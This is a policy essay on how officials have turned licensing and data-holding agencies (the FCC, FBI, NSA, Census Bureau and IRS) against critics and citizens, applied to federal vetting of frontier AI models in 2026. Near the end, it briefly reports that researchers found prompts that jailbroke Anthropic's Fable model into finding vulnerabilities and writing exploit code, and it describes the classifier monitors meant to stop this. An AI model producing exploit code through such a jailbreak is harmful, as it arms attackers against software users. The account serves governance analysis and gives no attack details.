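In 1964 WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate. When the station refused Cook's request for free time to reply, the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The justices reasoned that because frequencies are scarce, the government may require broadcasters to share them, and that the public's right to hear different views outweighs a broadcaster's right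 to choose what to air.

The Court did not know that Cook had been working with the Democratic National Committee on its campaign against conservative radio. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported this six years after the ruling in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975). He had little doubt that the White House had approved of the scheme.

This use of the fairness doctrine was repurposing, and few stations needed a formal order before they gave in. Some FCC staff may have believed they were applying a neutral rule to genuine complaints, which is part of why the method worked. The courts did not stop it. Conservative stations could also lose their licences, as WXUR near Philadelphia did. An FCC hearing examiner recommended renewing its licence, but the commission refused in 1970, partly on fairness grounds. According to a chronology in *Fairness Doctrine,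 1971-1974*, the appeals court accepted only the charge that WXUR had misled the FCC about its programme plans, and two of the judges attacked the doctrine. The FCC re-examined the doctrine in 1985, concluded that it discouraged stations from covering controversy, and stopped enforcing it in 1987.

### Nixon and the *Washington Post*

In 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, its parent company owned television stations in Miami and Jacksonville whose licences would soon need renewal. On a White House tape from that September, President Nixon told aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its stations. He had raised the subject a month earlier. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* for 9 August lists a dictated memo covering television licences, "post-election plans" and Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher.

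Around the turn of the year, rival groups challenged the licences of both Florida stations. Some of their members were Nixon's friends or fund-raisers. Nobody has proved that the White House organised the challenges, and it did not have to, because anyone could apply for a station's frequency when its licence expired. The challenges hurt the company without any action by the FCC. It spent more than $1 million on lawyers, and its share price fell by about half, though the whole stock market was also falling.

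The White House also put pressure on the local stations that carried network news. In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, who ran Nixon's Office of Telecommunications Policy, said in a speech that stations should answer for bias in the network programmes they broadcast. Three months later his office sent Congress a bill to lengthen their licences from three years to five (Office of Telecommunications Policy, 1973), but Congress never passed it.

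The FCC eventually renewed the *Post*'s licences, and the paper kept reporting on Watergate until Nixon resigned. Judging by the tapes, Nixon tried to repurpose the licensing process and failed because the commission did not do what he wanted. Commissioners then had more reason to think they could refuse than commissioners have had since *Slaughter*.

### Kimmel, September 2025

On 15 September 2025, ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel spoke in his monologue about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and President Trump's response to it. Two days later, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Cashe reports in *The Easy Way or the Hard Way* that Carr then told the companies to act on Kimmel or expect "additional work for the FCC ahead".

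Dorf on Law's *Wait! That's What Got Jimmy Kimmel Canceled?* (2025) points out that only ABC's local stations hold licences, not the network itself. Carr also addressed the stations, repeating Whitehead's argument but adding the threat of a penalty. In a transcript from FIRE, a free-speech group, he urged them to refuse the show because they were risking "fines or license revocations" over a pattern of news distortion.

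Within hours, Nexstar and Sinclair, which owned more than 60 ABC stations between them, said they would stop carrying Kimmel, and ABC suspended the show. Both groups had deals that required the FCC's approval (Keys, 2025, *Broadcasters who criticized Jimmy Kimmel have deals pending before FCC*). Nexstar wanted to merge with Tegna, another large owner of stations. A Nexstar spokesperson told Communications Daily that the company had not communicated with any government agency before its decision (*FCC Pressure on Networks Likely to Continue*, 2025). That may well be true, since Carr had made his wishes public.

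Carr (2025) wrote to senators on 25 September that he had not threatened to revoke licences if Disney, ABC's owner, kept Kimmel, and that each company had acted for its own business reasons. Stations may legally refuse network programmes, and some of their viewers were angry with Kimmel. But Carr's denial is hard to reconcile with his remarks about fines and revocations.

The FCC had issued no order, so ABC had nothing to appeal. Public outcry checked Carr instead. Disney brought Kimmel back within a week, and Nexstar and Sinclair followed on 26 September. Columbus (2025), in *How the FCC Chair Unplugged Jimmy Kimmel*, warns that other companies may not respond the same way.

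### How a threat works without an order

A broadcaster must ask the FCC to renew its licence, and it cannot know in advance what the FCC will count as serving the public interest. The commission very rarely refuses, but even a small risk matters when the owner could lose the station's entire value. Suppose a station is worth $400 million and its owner puts the chance of losing the licence at 1 per cent. The expected loss is $4 million, before any lawyers' fees. If dropping a programme for a week costs less than that, a cautious owner drops it, even though the owner would probably win in court.

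The owner's other business before the FCC adds to the pressure. Nexstar's purchase of Tegna was worth $6.2 billion, far more than Nexstar could earn from one talk show. The commission could put pressure on the company without threatening to block the deal, by asking more questions and delaying its decision.

An official who makes a threat like this risks little, because if the company gives in, a judge has nothing to review. If the company resists, the official can claim to have only expressed an opinion, which officials are generally free to do.

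### Conditions on mergers

The FCC has also obtained promises about news coverage through formal decisions. In July 2025 it approved, by two votes to one, Skydance's $8 billion purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS. According to the FCC (2025), Skydance promised in writing that the company's programming would include views from across the political spectrum and that CBS would report fairly. It also agreed to have no diversity programmes and to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to examine complaints of bias.

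Earlier that month Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought as a private citizen over a CBS interview. Trump claimed that Skydance would also run $20 million worth of public service announcements to his liking, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that Skydance had not denied this. No document shows that the approval depended on the settlement.

The promises about CBS are easier to judge, because the commission published them and its chairman, Brendan Carr, gave them as a reason for welcoming the deal. The 1934 Act forbids the FCC to impose conditions that interfere with free speech, but Skydance had volunteered these, though with $8 billion at stake it had every reason to. The FCC can consider the public interest broadly when it reviews mergers, so Carr could claim a legal basis. I still class the case as repurposing, because the commission used its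 control of licences to change how a particular news organisation covers politics, and nobody stopped it.

In March 2026 the FCC approved Nexstar's merger and waived its limits on how many stations one company may own (FCC, 2026). Nexstar promised more local news and agreed to sell six stations, but made no published promise about political viewpoints. The approval benefited a company that had pleased Carr, but this does not prove that he was repaying a favour. A federal court in California halted the merger in April.

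### The early review of ABC's licences

On 27 April 2026 Trump objected to another of Kimmel's jokes and called for ABC to fire him. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal, although none of their licences was due for renewal before 2028. ABC (2026) complained that it had 30 days to prepare applications that usually take months. The commission had not used this power in more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), and had never before used it on all of a network's own stations at once.

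*Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the FCC's defence. The commission began investigating Disney's employment practices for racial and other discrimination in March 2025, months before Carr said anything about Kimmel. Disney asked for more time and limited its answers. On 21 April 2026 it sent a response that FCC staff considered badly deficient, and a week later they ordered a review of ABC's licences under a rule that allows one when an investigation requires it. The FCC had called in another broadcaster's licences the day before. ABC's stations could stay on the air throughout the review and any appeal, and the commission said it had not decided the outcome.

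The chronology shows that the investigation began for a reason other than Kimmel. It explains less clearly why the FCC turned to the stations' licences when it did. Staff sent Disney their eleven-page list of faults in its answers only on 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the review, also points out that Sinclair had paid $100,000 to settle a federal race-discrimination case less than a year earlier, and the FCC had not called in Sinclair's licences.

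The FCC also argued that ABC had sued too soon and in the wrong court. It said that by law only an appeals court can review its licensing decisions, and only once they are final. If that were right, a broadcaster would have to endure the whole proceeding before a judge could ask why it had started, and an agency that mainly wanted to frighten the broadcaster could do so without ever issuing a decision that a court could review.

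Judge Loren AliKhan heard the case anyway. On 25 November 2026 she stopped the review while the lawsuit continues, finding that ABC would probably prove the FCC had retaliated against it for its speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote. Butts (2026) reports in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that Carr says the FCC will appeal. Unless a higher court disagrees, a judge has blocked this attempt to repurpose the FCC's licensing power.

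In October, with the midterm elections weeks away, ABC's lawyer told the court that the review was already affecting the network's editorial decisions (PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026)), but the ruling did not come until three weeks after the vote. AliKhan's order stops the licence review, but it would not prevent Carr from making more threats on podcasts. She declined to forbid other threats, "formal or informal", because ABC had not specified what they might be, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*.

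### Is the FCC a safety regulator?

One argument for counting the FCC as a safety regulator is that radio interference can block a ship's distress call. Like the FAA, the FCC employs engineers, writes technical standards and licenses an activity that would not work without rules. It also follows the same administrative law as other regulators. Excluding it because officials have misused it would make safety regulators look less prone to misuse than they are.

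But the FCC fits the definition of a technical-safety regulator poorly, because talk shows are not hazardous products and the public-interest test was never limited to hazards. The NRC has to decide whether a reactor is safe, and the FDA whether a drug works. The FCC decides whether a station has served the public, which invites an opinion about its programmes. In these episodes, officials used rules about fairness, ownership, employment and news distortion, and never falsely claimed that a station's signal was causing interference. That supports the idea that a narrow technical standard is hard to use against a critic.

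I would therefore leave broadcast licensing out of the safety class and treat it as a warning about any agency that licenses speakers. The class is so small that including or excluding one agency can change the base rate a lot. Even without the FCC, the class does not have a clean record, since the FAA closed the airspace over Ferguson and the FDA blocked imports of mifepristone.

### Chatbots and broadcasters

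An AI overseer might be a safety regulator by law and still license speakers. Chatbots answer questions about elections, abortion and presidents, so a politician can dislike a model's answers as much as Trump disliked Kimmel's jokes. If the law required approval for each new frontier model, a developer would need approval every few months, whereas broadcasters renew their licences every eight years. Large developers also have other business with the government, including contracts and mergers. And if the law required models to be "safe" or "fair" without saying how to test for it, the standard would be about as vague as the FCC's "public interest" standard.

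AI companies would have a better legal defence than broadcasters. The reasoning in *Red Lion* depends on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which the government gives to broadcasters for free. Compute is scarce too, but AI companies buy it. Carr told the senators that broadcasters are "simply different" from cable channels, podcasts and online platforms, which do not have the same duties to the public. First Amendment protection is less certain for text that a model generates than for words that a person chose.

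Pressure on an AI company would also be harder to notice. Millions of people knew within a day that Kimmel was off the air, and their anger brought him back. A developer that wanted to please an official could retrain its model to avoid a subject or soften its criticism, and users would see only a slightly different answer.

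## Agencies that hold data about people: the FBI and NSA, the Census Bureau and the tax service

Unlike the FCC, which could frighten broadcasters but had no files on their viewers, the FBI and the NSA hold records on enormous numbers of people. Their history is the main reason anyone expects officials to turn an AI overseer against citizens. How far that history applies to AI oversight depends on whether these agencies went wrong because they worked on security or because they held the records. The Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) help separate the two explanations because they hold records on most Americans but are not security agencies.

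### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

In August 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a secret programme to disrupt the American Communist Party. Over the next 15 years it extended the programme to socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, black civil-rights and nationalist groups, and the student left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, pressed employers to fire people, and spread false rumours that activists were police informers. Headquarters approved 2,370 of these operations.

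The FBI first justified its surveillance of Martin Luther King by citing suspected Communists among his advisers. Its agents later bugged his hotel rooms. In November 1964 the FBI mailed him recordings of his private life with an anonymous letter that served no counterintelligence purpose. King understood the letter as a suggestion that he kill himself.

COINTELPRO ended because of a burglary. In March 1971 a group of activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the stolen files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme the following month. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated it in 1975 and 1976, along with the rest of American intelligence.

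The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters, and the NSA had obtained copies of millions of private telegrams from the cable companies. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let agencies collect political intelligence, and some had encouraged it. It blamed the lack of outside checks and vague terms such as "subversion", which put no limit on whom agents could investigate.

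This is the clearest case of repurposing in the comparison. Some of the targets were violent, above all the Klan, but the FBI could have helped prosecute them. In response, the Justice Department issued guidelines for FBI investigations, and Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to approve wiretaps in intelligence cases.

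### The NSA's telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had no court order at first, but from May 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that almost everyone's records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. Judges on the surveillance court repeatedly accepted this argument in secret.

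The court required analysts to start each search of the records from a phone number reasonably suspected of being linked to a terrorist group. They could then follow its contacts for three steps. If each person had called 100 others, three steps would reach about a million people.

The NSA broke even these rules. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been checking new records daily against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The court restricted the programme for several months. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists.

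The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme in 2014. It found no terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and no sign that officials had used them against political opponents. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the collection. Congress voted to end it a month later, and the NSA stopped that November. Under a replacement scheme, telephone companies kept the records and answered narrower requests. The NSA abandoned that scheme too, after receiving records it had no right to, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

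On this evidence the telephone programme was function creep. Lawyers interpreted the word "relevant" so broadly that a power to demand particular records came to cover the phone records of the whole country. The government said it used the records only to look for terrorists, and that may be true. But by 2013 the NSA had records showing who most Americans knew, and a later government with other aims could have searched them.

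### Secret searches in drug cases

The Patriot Act also allowed delayed-notice search warrants. Police normally tell people when they search their homes, but these warrants let officers enter in secret, look around or take photographs, and tell the occupant weeks or months later. A judge must agree that immediate notice could do harm, for example by letting a suspect flee or destroy evidence.

Supporters presented delayed-notice warrants as a tool against terrorism, but the statute covered any federal crime. Between 2006 and 2009 courts issued 1,755 of these warrants, 1,618 of them in drug cases and 15 in terrorism cases. In the year to September 2013 investigators made 11,129 requests, including requests to extend earlier delays. Of these, 51 (about 0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism and more than 9,000 concerned drugs.

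These figures show how far the use of a power can differ from the case made for it, and they are often cited as proof that emergency powers spread. They are weaker evidence of abuse, because some courts had allowed secret searches before 2001, the text of the law never limited them to terrorism, and a judge approved each warrant. Drug dealers are also ordinary targets for the police, so the figures show function creep at most. The figures are public because Congress later required the courts to report them every year.

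### Section 702 and the 278,000 searches

The most recent dispute is about Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets the government collect foreigners' emails, calls and messages from American companies if it believes the targets are abroad. The surveillance court approves general procedures once a year but does not review each target. ODNI, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

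When a target writes to someone in the United States, the government also collects the American's side of the conversation. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of the targets, but its agents can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. They must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

Agents often broke this rule. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reported that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times, according to a newly released court opinion from April 2022. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that those affected included people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the 6 January 2021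 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The total exaggerates the number of bad decisions. Agents could run a "batch job", which searched for a long list of names with a single justification, so one agent who misjudged a list of 19,000 people produced 19,000 improper searches. The FBI's software also included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing. The Justice Department's auditors blamed many other violations on a basic misunderstanding of the rule.

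It is harder to say whether these searches were repurposing. A law about foreigners abroad does not explain a search for everyone police arrested at a protest. But agents searched for both left-wing protesters and right-wing rioters, and no evidence has emerged that the FBI used the results to punish anyone for their politics. Agents seem to have treated the database as one more place to check a name, which makes most of the searches unlawful function creep. This is a fairly generous reading, since the public knows much more about whom agents searched for than about what they did afterwards.

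### The fall in searches

In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. From 2022 the deputy director had to approve searches about politicians and journalists. In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for almost every search about an American, and required the Justice Department to audit all searches about Americans.

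Searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The inspector general reported that auditors had checked 9,089 searches, including repeats, from the first year under the new law and found 127 violations, or 1.4 per cent. Only 68 of those failed the requirement that a search be likely to find foreign intelligence, and 37 of the 68 were typing errors. In a 2026 report, PCLOB also credited the approval rules with reducing violations, though Trump had dismissed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025.

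Defenders of the agencies can fairly say that government lawyers, not leakers, found most of the improper searches, and that the court's criticism led to changes that worked. The inspector general thought the widespread violations of a few years earlier had stopped. Some officials worried that agents had become too cautious and might miss a threat. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702.

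But the figures depend on the FBI recording its searches, and it did not record all of them. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, describes a "filtering" tool that let FBI agents search the data without recording a reason, getting approval or being audited. The Justice Department discovered the tool in August 2024 and shut it down early the next year. Press reports cited by the Brennan Center say the surveillance court found in March 2026 that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had their own. The court's opinion is still secret. If the reports are right, the true number of searches is unknown for both 2024 and 2025, and the real rate of violations may not be 1.4 per cent.

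The fall from 119,383 is too large to dismiss, and the end of the big batch jobs probably accounts for much of it. The trend since 2024 is less certain, because the uncounted searches could outnumber the counted ones.

Other audits have similar weaknesses. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, examined "assessments", inquiries that the FBI can open without any factual evidence of a crime. It found that the FBI relied on its staff to report their own violations, although the bureau believed this undercounted them. An earlier inspector general's report, summarised in EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), found that the FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about basic definitions and were slow to tell the surveillance court about violations.

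The rule on politicians and journalists also depends heavily on one person. Congress barred political appointees from approving such searches, but left the decision to the deputy director. In March 2025 that job went to Dan Bongino, a conservative talk-show host who had never worked for the FBI. The FBI classed the job as a career position, so the ban did not apply to him. The inspector general found no violation of the ban in a review that covered only Bongino's first few weeks. Bongino declined to be interviewed for it. The head of the FBI's internal audit office resigned that April, after the bureau decided to abolish the position of audit head and merge the office into another division.

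### A law that has lapsed and a programme that continues

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The day before, Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement had joined most House Democrats to defeat a short extension. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that Democrats did not trust the administration with the power, and that Trump then refused to approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

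The collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved a new one-year order in March. Companies must still comply with these orders. The surveillance court upheld similar wording in an earlier law in 2008. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

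In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, and some members of both parties hoped to do so before the new Congress took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) lists two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among those pressing for this. One plan was to add the law to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not decided whether to do so as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the privacy site anoni.net.

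The courts may settle the warrant question first. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 district court decision, the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The case went to a federal appeals court in New York.

### The census and Japanese Americans

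If a security mission fully explained why agencies misuse personal data, agencies that only count people or collect taxes would rarely do so. The Census Bureau is a good test of this because it has no police powers and has depended for a century on a promise of confidentiality. By 1940, federal law allowed it to use people's answers only for statistics.

Within days of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Census Bureau was publishing tables that showed where Japanese Americans lived. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the Army to remove people from military areas, and the bureau sent one of its senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to help on the West Coast. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer reconstructed these events from government archives and showed that the bureau gave the Army counts for areas as small as a city block.

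The Army could plan the removal from these tables even though they contained no names. It divided the coast into 108 districts of about 1,000 Japanese Americans each and removed them one district at a time. Its planners had to know how many people lived on each block to draw these districts and to work out how many buses and beds each would need. The Army eventually sent about 120,000 people to camps, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens.

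In March 1942 Congress suspended the Census Bureau's confidentiality rule for the rest of the war. Seltzer and Anderson found that in August 1943 the Treasury Department asked the bureau for the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, while its Secret Service was investigating a threat against the president. The bureau supplied 79 names, with addresses and other details, in about a week. It had long maintained that it never released information about individuals during the war. Its director apologised in 2000 for its part in the internment, seven years before Seltzer and Anderson published their evidence about the names.

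The block tables are a case of repurposing. People had answered the census so that the government could count the population, but officials used their answers to imprison them, and nobody stopped this. The 79 names are a less clear case. A threat to the president is a real reason to investigate somebody, but having Japanese ancestry and living in Washington is not.

The confidentiality rule returned in 1947, and the bureau's later conduct suggests that it mattered. By the bureau's own account, the Secret Service asked around 1950 for information about people living near President Truman's temporary home, and this time the bureau refused. In 1980, FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado with a search warrant and left without any confidential records. Employees who disclose answers now face up to five years in prison.

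### The tax service and immigration enforcement

The IRS holds people's addresses, employers, incomes and family details. Presidents have long found this information useful. The Kennedy administration used tax audits against right-wing broadcasters. The Church Committee found that between 1969 and 1973 a special IRS unit had kept files on more than 11,000 people and groups, many chosen for their politics. In September 1972 Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz. Shultz told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe.

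Until 1976, a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. Congress then made returns confidential unless a statute specifically allowed disclosure. Under one exception, an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax may ask the IRS for limited information about a person if it supplies the person's name and address and identifies the officials working on the case.

In February 2025 the IRS turned down a request from the Department of Homeland Security for the addresses of about 700,000 people it wanted to deport. On 7 April the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement to share addresses under the criminal exception. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned soon afterwards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the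 IRS gave it about 47,000.

On paper, the agreement followed the statute. Congress allowed the IRS to help with criminal cases, and staying in the country after a final deportation order can be a crime. For that reason, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement in May 2025, and an appeals panel agreed with her in February 2026.

A second lawsuit challenged what the IRS had done. On 21 November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ordered it to stop sharing addresses with ICE in this way. ICE had named a single official as the person working on all 1.28 million cases, which made it hard to believe these were real criminal investigations. The judge later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times, mostly by giving ICE addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper address itself. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the addresses it had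 received.

On 8 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. The order is preliminary, so the judges decided only that the sharing was probably illegal. The sharing remains blocked while the lawsuit continues.

The IRS collected the addresses to send people tax forms and refunds, and many immigrants had supplied them because the government had promised to keep them private. ICE wanted to repurpose them to find and detain people. Courts stopped this only after ICE had the 47,000 addresses.

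### Who asks, and who finds out

The census and tax cases show that data can be misused even when a civil agency holds it. But the security mission may still be partly to blame. The Army and the Secret Service wanted the census data, and ICE wanted the tax data. In each case, an agency that exists to find or detain people asked a civil agency for help. Nixon's list came from the White House, which had its own reasons. A civil agency with detailed records is therefore exposed to demands from other parts of the government, whatever their aims at the time.

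The history of nuclear regulation fits this explanation. The AEC had the FBI's files on scientists, and Strauss used them against Oppenheimer. The NRC inherited few such files, and no comparable case has come to light since. An AI overseer that could demand AI companies' logs of users' conversations would be more like the IRS than the NRC, whatever its statute called it. The NSA already has a part in testing AI models, and it could take an interest in those logs even if it did not run the overseer.

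Nobody can calculate from these cases whether security agencies misuse data more often than civil ones. The IRS and the Census Bureau have handled billions of records with few known scandals, while the FBI had a programme devoted to political sabotage. That difference is probably real, though part of it may be due to how hard investigators have looked at each agency. Confidentiality laws seem to help while they are in force, but Congress can suspend them in a war, and an administration can try to interpret their exceptions broadly.

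Secrecy affects how long misuse lasts. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before the burglary, and the NSA collected telephone records for about 12 before Snowden. A civil agency can also keep a secret. Seltzer and Anderson's account of the Treasury's request for names came 64 years after the request. By contrast, the tax agreement became public the day officials signed it, because immigrant groups had already sued and the government had to file a copy in court.

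Early knowledge matters because people cannot usually sue over surveillance they cannot prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed their case 5–4 because they could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted their messages. By contrast, Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeals court found that the groups challenging the IRS had the right to sue.

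## US vetting of frontier models in 2026

The NSA now decides which American AI models need special handling before release, in addition to its surveillance work. President Trump gave it that job on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for every customer. This was the first large use of federal power over AI model releases, and Congress had passed no law for the purpose.

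### Executive Order 14409

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of a model called Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software weaknesses to distribute widely.

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified benchmark to test a model's cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting White House advisers and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points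 out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The tests cover only cyber skills, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

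The 30 days end when a developer's trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 September would give the government access from 2 August. The order doesn't limit how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public might get it in October or never. The order also doesn't define "trusted partner".

Trump added a clause stating that none of this authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which would have been approval regulation. Under another clause, standard in such orders, the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A developer therefore cannot use the order to sue if it thinks the NSA has misclassified its model or that a rival became a trusted partner as a favour.

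Developers who take part also disclose a lot of information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* predicts that officials will ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety test results. It also warns that collecting these details in federal systems could attract hackers.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and sent requests that looked like hacking to a less capable model instead.

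Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) mentions a Politico report that officials also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but the effect of this directive was new. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Transformer argues that the government knew this would happen and used export controls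 to block the model for Americans too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company learned from conversations that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could do it.

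Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Bove, these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. GovCon Wire noted that the Commerce Department had not said how it chose them. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

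By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, lend staff and computing power for official tests, and share its reports on hackers before publishing them. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Bove observes that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off at will.

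The episode resembles the FAA's flight bans more than the FDA's drug reviews. The directive took effect at once, without published evidence or a chance to object. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts such controls from public comment and ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the directive violated the Constitution, but it complied and negotiated.

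### A request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned an open release, but on 26 June it instead offered a preview, at first to 20 partners whose names it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

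OpenAI went along with this but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

The government issued no order to OpenAI, just as the FCC issued none when Carr wanted Kimmel off the air. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a two-week delay was minor and the company had been discussing its plans with officials. But it had just watched Anthropic refuse a similar request and lose its best product within days, which gave every developer reason to expect punishment for refusing the White House.

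### A framework the public cannot read

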